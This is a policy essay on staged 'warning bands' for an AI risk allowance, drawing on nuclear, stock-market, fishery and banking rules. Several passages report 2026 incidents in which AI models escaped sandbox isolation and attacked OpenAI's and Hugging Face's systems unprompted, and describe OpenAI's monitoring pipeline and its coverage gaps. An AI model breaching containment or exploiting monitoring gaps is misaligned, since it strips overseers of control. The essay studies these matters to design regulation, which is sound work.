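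Nuclear operators need a rule for returning to green, because their cumulative measure would otherwise only rise. According to Weglian, a plant can reset the count either once its risk has fallen close to the normal level or every week to match its work schedule. The weekly reset can let risk build up unnoticed unless someone also keeps a longer count. A plant that added 0.9 in a million every week would never turn yellow, but after a year it would have added about 4.7 in 100,000, nearly five times what the NRC allows for extended repairs.

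An AI regulator should avoid the same mistake by not giving its bands an expiry date. If the band at 70 lapsed after six months, developers could return to full speed even though no more of the allowance was left than before.

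## Choosing what each band requires

A warning band only helps if developers use the allowance more slowly inside it than they did before. The points they use each month are:

releases per month × points per release

A restriction can reduce the number of releases or the points each release uses. Slowing scaling, for example by capping computing power or delaying a training run, mainly reduces the number of releases. Extra scrutiny reduces the points per release if somebody acts on the findings. Limits on deployment, such as selling a model only to approved customers, also reduce the points per release, because fewer people can misuse the model.

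OpenAI and Anthropic tried versions of all these restrictions in the second half of 2026, on terms they set themselves.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards turned down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

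The next slowdown began with a test result for Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

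The threshold matters because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, but only before release at the lower High level. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also said government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model.

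On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. OpenAI gave both the July incident and the Astra result as reasons for the slowdown, whereas Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, presented it as a reaction to a model's escape.

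OpenAI stopped again on September 20. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) is a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge, so its details may be inaccurate. According to the summary, a model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reached the internet. OpenAI then halted all training and evaluation of its top models, and any use of them with tools. The pause apparently lasted 11 days. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments and the return to frontier training.

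At the end of November, Anthropic slowed down by postponing its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from that month to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

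Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers got better at catching misuse, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. More than 100 employees were moving to safety and security work, and dozens had already moved. The company won't use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the 14 days after training it.

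| Slowdown | Cause | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Incident | Frontier models running code or internet tools in research clusters | Until each workload passed a review |
| OpenAI, August 7 | Threshold | Work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules | Much of it still on hold on August 18 |
| OpenAI, August | Incident and threshold | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
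| OpenAI, September 20 | Incidents | Training, evaluation and tool use of top models | Apparently 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Precaution | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

Of these cases, only the Astra restrictions of August 7 were clearly a response to a threshold, so they are the closest to a warning band. OpenAI announced them the day after reaching its conclusion, and it acted because it could not rule out the danger. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had decided that a model was below a threshold while admitting that this was becoming hard to establish. OpenAI's approach to uncertainty is the better one to copy, because a regulator that waits for proof that the running total has crossed 70 will usually start the band late.

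After an incident, a company has an obvious reason to stop, and everyone inside it can see what needs fixing, but a warning band has to slow developers down when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic's delay suggests that a company will sometimes accept such a slowdown. Only weeks earlier, though, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI speeding up research, and nobody outside can tell how much that influenced the decision.

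Very little is known about whether any of this made catastrophe less likely. OpenAI described the security it had added but published no comparison of how its models behaved before and after. If the escape that led to the September pause happened after the August work, that work had left at least one way out. Better monitoring also finds more incidents, so a run of reported incidents might partly reflect better monitoring. The most concrete result is from Anthropic, which found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, but it's unclear how many were serious or how many it would have fixed anyway.

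Liu (2026), in the Chinese-language article *Slamming on the brakes* for the business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said the August pause would affect later ones. Liu also quotes sceptics who pointed out that outsiders can't distinguish a pause for safety from a training run that went badly. Investors disappointed by OpenAI's revenue growth were putting pressure on the company at the time. That pressure makes the pause look more costly, but it would also have given OpenAI a motive to find a flattering explanation for a delay.

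### Slowing down training

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that researchers could have done little with the extra time from the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach them much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks current models are very informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A band that slows training should therefore not restrict safety research. OpenAI did something like this in August when it moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first.

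The simplest way to slow training is to cap the computing power that a developer may use for one run. Large runs occupy many chips for weeks, so inspectors who can see a data centre's records have a good chance of spotting a violation. The cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given model halves every year, after two years a developer can stay within the cap and train a model that would once have needed four times the cap. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady. Developers could also split the work into several smaller runs, so the rule should count all the computing power that goes into a model, including reinforcement learning.

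Delaying a run is harder to check. A company can announce a six-week delay to a run that wouldn't have been ready anyway, and only someone who has seen its earlier plans would know. This is another reason for the regulator to collect developers' plans in advance.

How much a real delay hurts a company depends on how close its competitors are. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

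Anthropic's 14-day wait is a different kind of restriction. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, which then do the same. How much time it adds depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose that research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of w days, researchers have to carry on with the old model, so they complete only as much as the new one would have helped them do in w/s days. The wait therefore delays the next model by:

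w × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old speed | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The formula assumes that the old model couldn't finish the job during the wait. The delay is small when a new model is only slightly better, and it grows as self-improvement becomes stronger, which is when a regulator most wants it. But a 14-day wait can never add more than 14 days per generation, and at present it probably adds about a week or less unless new models more than double the speed of research. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer.

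A waiting period has several loopholes. The company decides which models advance the frontier, and it could split a large advance into several small ones that each fall short of the definition. Researchers can use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, and some of that work, such as finding why a model makes mistakes, also helps make the next model more capable. Anthropic's waiting period starts when training ends, so a carelessly worded rule might not cover a nearly finished model. Internal records would show which model did what, but an evaluator would need an employee's level of access to read them.

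Slower training doesn't reduce releases immediately, because developers can still release models they have already finished. A band could limit releases directly, as in the running example, but if training continued at full speed, each permitted release would be a bigger advance on the last and might use more than 5 points. A regulator that limits releases should therefore slow training as well.

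### Testing and outside evaluators

Suppose an outside evaluation leads developers to fix the causes of a fifth of each model's risk. Each release then uses 4 points instead of 5, so the 30 points between 70 and 100 allow seven releases instead of six. Scrutiny may help more by reducing the error in the running total, which lets the regulator leave a smaller margin before the limit.

In OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of that handoff. In the most serious cases, on-call staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore stop in about an hour, while the regulator in the running example takes two months to impose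 a restriction. A regulator couldn't match that speed, but it could require every developer to have such a system before the total reaches a band.

The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it covers, which is enough to tempt a developer to leave some work unmonitored. Before July, OpenAI concentrated on the activities it considered most dangerous and didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Any rule about scrutiny should specify what it covers, because a developer that can choose will tend to watch the runs it already worries about.

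Outsiders still have to trust that the system exists and that staff act on its alerts. To address this, Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Amodei says it has since begun. The evaluators could also check the other restrictions, since they would see whether a training run really started late and which model the researchers were using.

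Outside evaluators may struggle to stay independent. An evaluator that works inside a company only at the company's invitation has a reason to stay on good terms, and the few organisations with the necessary skills may want to work with several developers for years. A legal right of access would remove part of this pressure. Developers will also worry about their secrets leaking, especially if the same evaluator visits their rivals.

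When a warning band requires sign-off, someone outside the company should make the final decision, because the strength of the check depends on who gives it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision. This is a sensible way to run a company, but the leaders who can reject the advice are also responsible for revenue.

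Developers can evade scrutiny by training a model to do well on the expected tests, or by repeating the tests until one goes well. A risk allowance also penalizes thorough testing, because assessors count more points against a developer whose tests reveal a danger. The regulator can counter this by choosing the tests itself and assigning any untested model the highest plausible number of points, so that testing would usually lower a developer's total.

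### Limiting who can use a model

On November 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which finds security flaws and develops fixes for them. Only a small number of approved customers could use it at first because of fears that misuse could make cyberattacks much more powerful, as Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope of its users' authorised work. For a tool like this, a short list of customers may preserve much of the benefit, since a few large security teams can protect software that millions of people use. Limiting a general-purpose model to so few customers would sacrifice much more of its benefit.

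A regulator can also restrict what a model may do. When OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra, it cut the model's access to networks and tools. A model that can't reach the internet can't attack someone else's computers directly, though it can still give a person dangerous advice. Losing that access also stops the model from doing much of the work that customers now pay agents to do.

Limits on deployment don't address internal risk. Suppose 2 of the 5 points for a careful release come from training and internal use, and 3 from what happens after release. If restricting a model to approved users removes five sixths of the risk after release, the model uses 2.5 points instead of 5. If the developer never releases it, it still uses 2. The attack on Hugging Face came from models in an internal test, so an "internal use only" rule would not have prevented it. A model kept inside the company can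 also keep helping to build the next one.

Outsiders can partly check whether a model is restricted to selected users by trying to buy it. They would need the developer's records to find out who the approved customers are and whether those customers share their access. A rule that allows "selected users" should cap their number, or a developer could gradually approve most of its customers.

People who can't get access to a model may try to copy it through distillation, which means collecting its answers and using them to train another model. The new model then has some of the same abilities without the original safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats this as a safety problem, particularly when copiers obtain the exact reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's defences include looking for coordinated campaigns and shutting them down. Such campaigns are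 easier to notice when there are fewer users, but anyone who stole the weights would get around limits on access completely.

The burden falls on customers as well as developers. Anton Leicht, who writes the AI policy newsletter *Threading the Needle*, predicted in May that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective. If regulators choose who gets the strongest models, they will face pressure to favour large companies and government agencies, which can most easily show that they are trustworthy.

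### What Amodei and Leicht propose

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He considered this urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

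In November he turned this into an outline for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
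- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

According to Parekh, the legal waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted for itself. The difference makes sense because a law would also delay Anthropic's American rivals. It also shows how far a company's voluntary restriction may fall short of what its chief executive thinks the industry needs.

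None of the five rules adds up risk across models, but a regulator with an allowance could still use most of them as a band's requirements, because they already specify who has to do what. Amodei would let individual states set stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". He thinks careful operation and moderate caution won't be enough for much more powerful systems.

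Leicht's "Putting Pacing Into Practice" (November 2026) sorts the options differently, into input limits such as a cap on computing power, safety gates such as an evaluation that a model must pass, and speed limits such as a 60-day wait. A developer with a safe model can get through a gate quickly, which rewards safety work but also rewards anyone who learns to pass the test. A wait is the same length for everyone, so developers can't shorten it by gaming a test, but it doesn't reward careful developers either. Using both in a band makes sense for this reason, and also because requiring more safety work had only a modest effect in Gan's model when nothing limited speed.

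Others in the industry want something similar, at least in principle. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. OpenAI says it favours combining joint action by the companies with government measures, and it has promised concrete proposals on pacing. It echoed the call for guardrails on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

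### Rivals abroad and the antitrust suit

Every restriction above has a loophole, and a determined developer would probably use several at once. It could split a training run, label some of its capability research as safety work, and approve a long list of "selected" customers. That is a good reason to combine restrictions that leave different kinds of evidence, such as chip records, internal logs and sales records. A developer could also evade a hard stop by hiding a training run, so the loopholes aren't a strong reason to prefer one.

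Foreign competition is a more serious objection. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If new models double the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets American companies back 45 days per generation, and four generations would use up a six-month lead. A 60-day wait would use it up in six generations. This assumes that Chinese developers don't slow down at all and don't depend on copying American models. Amodei wants to protect the lead through tighter export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China on safety. If neither works, a national band can last only as long as the lead does, or as long as the government is willing to fall behind.

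Domestic rivals are less of a problem for a regulator than for a company that slows down alone, because the regulator's bands would apply to all of them. Constantin points out that one day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement with a leap in its Gemini models.

Companies that try to slow down together without a law requiring it may face a lawsuit. The heads of several competitors endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, according to Parekh. Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Such agreements draw antitrust scrutiny because customers have less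 choice and often pay higher prices when companies jointly hold back a product.

Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An antitrust suit is a much greater threat to voluntary bands than to legal ones. If four developers privately agree to make one release every two months, they look a lot like a cartel limiting its output, whatever their reasons. A developer that follows the same schedule because the law requires it has made no such agreement. Even under a law, the developers should send their release plans to the regulator and not to each other.

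### Three bands for the running example

The best guide to the order of the restrictions is how long each takes to work. Slowing training affects releases only months later, as Altman's comment about the August pause suggests, so it should start in the first band. A limit on who may use a model works on the day of release, so it can wait until the last band.

Scrutiny is relatively cheap, so it should begin before any of the bands. Evaluators should be inside all four companies from the start of the period to keep the running total accurate and to learn how each company works. At 85 points, they gain the power to block a release.

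A third slowdown adds little, so the third band needs its own justification, which here is that it saves points. With 5 points left, developers can make one general release or, on the figures above, two releases to approved users at 2.5 points each.

If every release is careful and the restrictions take effect immediately, the total goes from 70 to 100 in 22 months. Developers release five models to the public and two to approved users. Without bands, they would release six models to the public in six months.

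| Running total | What the band requires | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| From 70 | One release every two months across the industry, a cap on the size of new training runs, and a 60-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Slower training takes months to affect releases, and there are still enough points left for the time gained to be useful |
| From 85 | One release every four months, and only with the approval of outside evaluators | An error in the count could now use up most of what is left, and the evaluators already know the companies |
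| From 95 | Releases to approved users only, with restricted tools, one every four months, and none that would take the total above 100 | The limit on users works immediately, costs customers the most, and makes the last 5 points go further |

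## Keeping the bands from causing an earlier rush

The main objection to warning bands is that each has its own trigger, so developers who would have hurried to release models before 100 points may hurry before 70 instead. Whether they do depends on how much missing the trigger would delay a release and how much the developer loses by hurrying.

### How small a step has to be

In the running example, the first band lengthens the gap between releases from about four weeks to eight. Suppose that all four developers have a model nearly ready, and that the regulator keeps any model submitted before the trigger on the old timetable. For the last developer in the queue, three gaps each grow by four weeks, so submitting after the trigger adds 12 weeks of waiting. If hurrying costs that developer the equivalent of four weeks of sales, it still gains eight weeks of sales by hurrying, so the band causes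 a rush.

The regulator could instead lengthen the gap by one week at each of four triggers. The gap still reaches eight weeks, but missing any one trigger adds only three weeks. A developer that hurries then loses four weeks to save three, so it does better to finish its tests.

| How the gap grows | Extra wait for missing the trigger | Gain from hurrying | Rush? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | Yes |
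| In four steps, passed one at a time | 3 weeks | −1 week | No |
| In four steps, two passed together | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | Yes |

The last row shows the weakness of small steps. If the running total passes two triggers in quick succession, a developer can avoid the effects of both by hurrying one release. This could happen if several developers release at once, or if assessors discover that an old model is more dangerous than they thought and raise the total by 10 points overnight. To prevent such a rush, the rule could limit the gap's growth to one week in any eight-week period, however many triggers the total has passed. The drawback is that developers would use points faster than planned until the restrictions catch up.

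Small steps also have to start earlier. If each step must take effect before the total reaches the next trigger, and the response lag is eight weeks, the four triggers fall at about 50, 60, 68 and 74 points. The gap then reaches eight weeks when the total is 80, the same as with a single trigger at 70, but the first restriction comes 20 points sooner. All four steps change the same number, so the regulator can write them as one schedule instead of negotiating four sets of rules.

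The arithmetic also requires a limit of one release every four weeks, applied from the start of the period. Without it, all four developers could release in the same week just below the first trigger, and the last of them would avoid a 15-week wait. The limit places little burden on developers because it matches the industry's normal pace.

A regulator won't know exactly how much a company loses by rushing, and the amount will differ between companies. A developer that loses only 2 weeks by cutting its tests would still rush to avoid a 3-week step. If being first to market wins customers permanently, each week of waiting costs more than a week of sales, so the steps have to be even smaller.

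Small steps can't prevent a rush for the last few points before the stop at 100, so something else has to. With the three bands in the running example, careful developers reach the stop after 36 months and must wait out the remaining 24 months of the five-year period. Dividing that wait into 3-week steps would take about 35 steps.

### China's trading halts of January 2016

Many stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading when prices move too far in a day. China introduced one on January 1, 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell by 5 percent from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7 percent, it stopped for the day.

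On January 4, the first day of trading, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. It was down 7 percent at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed, according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On January 7, the index fell 5 percent within twelve minutes of the opening. After trading resumed, the decline reached 7 percent in only one minute, DW reported, so investors could trade for about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days in which the market had lost more than a tenth of its value.

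Analysts and investors thought the triggers were too low and too close together, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). After the first halt, the index could fall only two more percentage points before the market closed for the day. Anyone who wanted to sell that day had to sell at once, and their selling pushed the index towards the second trigger. A rush before an AI trigger would reinforce itself in a similar way, because each rushed release uses 8 points instead of 5.

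Economists had predicted this behaviour. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Subrahmanyam showed that a trading halt can make prices less stable by leading people to trade earlier than they otherwise would. Jian and colleagues explain that some investors have to trade for reasons unrelated to news about the shares, and would normally spread their trades over time. As the price nears the trigger, they trade early to avoid being shut out. Economists call this the magnet effect. A developer that cuts its testing so that it can release before a trigger makes much the same choice.

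Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) reach a similar result in a different way in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast dividends will grow. The optimists would normally borrow to buy more shares. But they can't sell once trading halts, and if bad news then caused a large enough fall, they couldn't repay their loans. They therefore have to repay everything by the time of the halt, and the price then depends entirely on what the pessimists will pay, even if the pessimists own very little. The optimists anticipate this and start selling before the price reaches the trigger, which makes a halt more likely.

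Chen and colleagues point out that anyone relying on price records from before a circuit breaker existed can badly underestimate how often it will halt trading. An AI regulator who places warning bands using release records from before the bands existed could make the same mistake.

The evidence that this happened in China is suggestive. Jian and colleagues studied second-by-second prices of stock index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell an index at a later date. As the index approached a trigger, sudden price jumps became more likely, but ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price would be lower didn't change. They found no such pattern in a period before the circuit breaker when the index also moved far enough to have set it off. But the rule lasted only four days, and the regulator's spokesman admitted that it did more harm than good but denied that it was the main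 reason for the slump. Studies of other markets disagree about whether a magnet effect exists. The UK Government's *Stock market circuit breakers* notes that such halts are so rare that the effect is hard to test for reliably.

Something similar had happened in New York in October 1997. A 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index, about 4.5 percent, halted trading for half an hour. Prices fell to the second trigger, at 550 points or roughly 7 percent, 24 minutes after trading resumed. American regulators later moved the triggers much further apart, and they are now set at 7, 13 and 20 percent. In March 2020 the market hit the first trigger four times in ten days but never reached the second, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

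Economists disagree about whether those four halts did any good. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that they helped stabilise trading, although prices swung more just after each one. Chen told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without them. A later version of the study by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found signs of the magnet effect in American futures prices from 2013 to 2020, despite the wider gaps.

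Spacing probably explains some, but not all, of the difference between China and the United States. Chinese share prices normally move more, so a 5 percent fall is less unusual there. Individual investors also dominate the Chinese market, as Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*.

A trader can sell in seconds, while a developer needs weeks to finish a model, so AI triggers wouldn't fall within minutes of each other. Whether two triggers are too close depends on how the time between them compares with the time people need to act. If developers can bring a release forward by six weeks, two triggers are too close when the total passes both within that time, however many points separate them.

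### Fishing limits that tighten as the quota fills

A few American fisheries have used rules that closely resemble warning bands. From 2020, commercial boats in the Gulf of Mexico could land 1,000 pounds of greater amberjack per trip until the fleet had caught 75 percent of its annual target. After that, they could land only 250 pounds per trip. The rule was meant to make the season longer, according to the US government's Federal Register (2020).

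Unfortunately, there is no good measurement of whether it did. In 2023 the fleet exceeded its annual limit by 35,280 pounds, or about 35 percent, but the government published a much lower limit on June 15 and closed the fishery on June 18. Crews had presumably caught most of the fish under the old limit, so we can't infer much about the step from the excess.

Under the new limit, officials expected crews to reach the 75 percent step in February and the whole target in June. The fishery also closes from March to May to protect spawning fish, so crews would have had only about two months of fishing, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Final Rule to Revise the Gulf of Mexico Greater Amberjack* (2024). Officials therefore replaced the step with a flat limit of seven fish per trip, or about 210 pounds. They thought this would keep the season open until September, according to the Federal Register (2024).

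An emergency version of the seven-fish limit had been in effect since January 2024. Even so, the Gulf Council (2024), which helps manage the fishery, reported that crews would reach 75 percent of the target by mid-June, and the season ended on June 30. The total catch limit was smaller that year because the government had subtracted the excess from 2023, so 2024 wasn't a fair test of the flat limit either.

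The amberjack step probably came too late for so small a quota. About three quarters of trips landed 500 pounds or less, according to NOAA Fisheries (2024), so the initial 1,000-pound limit restrained few crews, and most of the quota had been caught by the time the step took effect. This is a reason to start an AI band early and gently. We can't tell from this evidence whether crews hurried to fish before the step. Officials removed a similar step for vermilion snapper in the South Atlantic in 2020 because they no longer saw a need for it, according to the Federal Register's *Fisheries of the Caribbean, Gulf of Mexico, and South Atlantic* (2020).

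Better measurements exist for limits that stay the same all season. Pulver, Stephen and colleagues, in *Retrospective Analyses of Commercial Trip Limit Efficacy in the Southeastern USA*, compared the effects of two such limits with officials' predictions. When the limit for snowy grouper doubled from 100 to 200 pounds per trip, the average catch per trip rose by 63 percent, almost exactly as predicted. But each month crews made 38 to 52 percent more trips that landed snowy grouper. Monthly catches more than doubled, and the fishery closed earlier than officials wanted.

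A new limit of 12 gray triggerfish per trip cut the catch per trip by 32 percent instead of the predicted 42 percent. The landed fish were 18 percent heavier on average than before, possibly because crews threw back small ones to keep larger ones. A band that limits the number of releases should therefore also limit the points developers use per month.

### Borrowing from bank regulation

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to guard against risks that build up across many banks at once, an approach called macro-prudential regulation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something similar for models that AI companies use internally. It draws on Basel III, international rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets and let regulators demand an extra buffer during credit booms.

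In Mehta's scheme, a company with a more dangerous model must accept stricter controls, such as isolation from networks, fewer tools, more audits and slower deployment. The main measure of danger is the computing power used to train the model (adjusted for better algorithms) multiplied by its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model that scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach therefore gets a twentieth of the danger score it would get if both were 1. Controls also become stricter if outside experts have spent little time trying to break the model, or if it behaves less safely under pressure.

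Mehta recognises that companies may race towards a milestone, or hide their progress, if stricter rules begin only once they cross it. Mehta proposes tightening controls gradually and predictably, and basing them on trailing measures, which look back over several weeks to a few quarters.

Suppose an AI regulator bases restrictions on the average number of points used per month over the past three months. Four developers normally use a combined 5 points a month. If they all rush a release in the same month, they use 32 points, and the average rises to 14 and stays there for three months. The rush brings on the restrictions that the developers wanted to avoid. But if the average covers the whole industry, a developer that rushes shares the resulting restrictions with the others, so a separate average for each company would deter it more.

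Trailing measures react slowly to real change. If developers go from 5 points a month to 20 and stay there, the three-month average is only 10 after the first month and doesn't reach 20 until they have used 60 points. Mehta therefore adds forward-looking triggers for sudden jumps, such as tightening controls immediately if a model crosses a set threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities. This is sensible, but it brings back a sharp trigger, and a company that expects a bad result has a reason to release a model before the test. The regulator can reduce this problem by choosing the test date instead of leaving it to the company.

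Mehta also wants thresholds to move with the pace of the industry, because companies find it harder to time their releases around a moving threshold. This conflicts with making restrictions predictable, since a developer that can't foresee the next step can't tell that it will be small. Mehta would also relax controls when progress slows. That suits a limit on the rate of risk but not a fixed allowance, because nothing restores the part already used. A trailing average could set the pace within a band, but the running total would still have to determine when the band begins.

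Many banks lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Regulators responded with a floor, so a bank's own calculation can't reduce its total below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. The same floor would be a useful precaution with AI developers. A developer with a standard charge of 5 points couldn't argue it below about 3.6.

Mehta reports no experiments and concedes that the measures could give false assurance because they are "estimates layered on estimates". Auditors can check a bank's accounts, but there is no equivalent record of a model's abilities. The proposal is best read as a list of design ideas that nobody has tried on AI.

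### Taking away the reward for hurrying

If the regulator assigns shares in advance, rivals can't use up each other's points. The halibut fishery ended its race this way. With warning bands, the regulator also has to give each developer its own triggers. Suppose each of the four developers has 25 points and enters the first band at 17.5. Then only its own releases can bring it to the trigger. If the bands still depend on the industry's total, a rival can set one off at any time, and developers again have a reason to hurry.

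The order of the queue shouldn't reward speed either. If releases are eight weeks apart and the regulator serves whoever submits first, a developer that moves up one place can release eight weeks sooner. A fixed rotation or a lottery removes this reason to rush. Without one, developers might behave like the crews Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan describe in a race to fish, who go out in bad weather, overload their boats and put off maintenance.

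The drawback of assigning shares is that companies will fight over them. Existing companies will want shares based on past releases, which would leave newcomers with nothing. A regulator could hold back some points for newcomers, but that leaves fewer for everyone else, and the points go unused if no newcomer appears.

Another remedy is to end the exemption for earlier models. If a band requires an outside check, the regulator could also require it for models already on sale, and withdraw any that fail. Developers would then gain little by releasing early. This remedy works better for outside checks and limits on users than for a longer gap between releases, because it's too late to delay the release of a model already on sale.

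Much of the harm would fall on customers. A hospital or bank that builds its software around a model could lose it at short notice, through no fault of its own. No one can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, so the rule could also encourage developers to publish them before a trigger. A regulator would have to forbid that or count it for more points.

Minimum test periods directly limit the rush. If every model must spend eight weeks in testing, a developer can't cut testing to one week to release before a trigger is reached. The period should begin when evaluators receive the finished model and restart after any major change. Otherwise, developers will submit an early version to start the period sooner. The drawback is that careful developers must also wait, even when their tests finish early and the total is far from a trigger. The rule also needs a standard for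 what the tests must cover, because eight weeks of poor testing would otherwise satisfy it.

### Keeping the trigger secret

A regulator might hope to prevent a rush by not telling developers where a band begins. Suppose they know only that the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 80 points, and that releasing after it has been crossed takes 12 weeks longer. At 60 points, the next careful release has a 1 in 4 chance of crossing it. Letting a rival release first then adds an expected delay of 3 weeks, the same as with a small step and less than the 4 weeks lost by hurrying. But each release that doesn't set off the band makes it more likely that the next one will.

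| Running total, if the band hasn't begun | Chance that the next careful release crosses the trigger | Expected extra wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 4 | 3 weeks |
| 65 | 1 in 3 | 4 weeks |
| 70 | 1 in 2 | 6 weeks |
| 75 | Certain | 12 weeks |

Once the total reaches 70 points, developers do better by hurrying. The total has an even chance of reaching 70 before the band begins, so secrecy prevents the rush only about half the time.

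The regulator could draw lots after each release, with a constant 1 in 4 chance that the band begins. The expected wait then stays at 3 weeks. However, if the draws start at 70 points, developers have about an 18 percent chance of making six careful releases and reaching 100 without the band ever starting. The regulator would also find it hard to explain to the public why a safety rule depends on a lottery.

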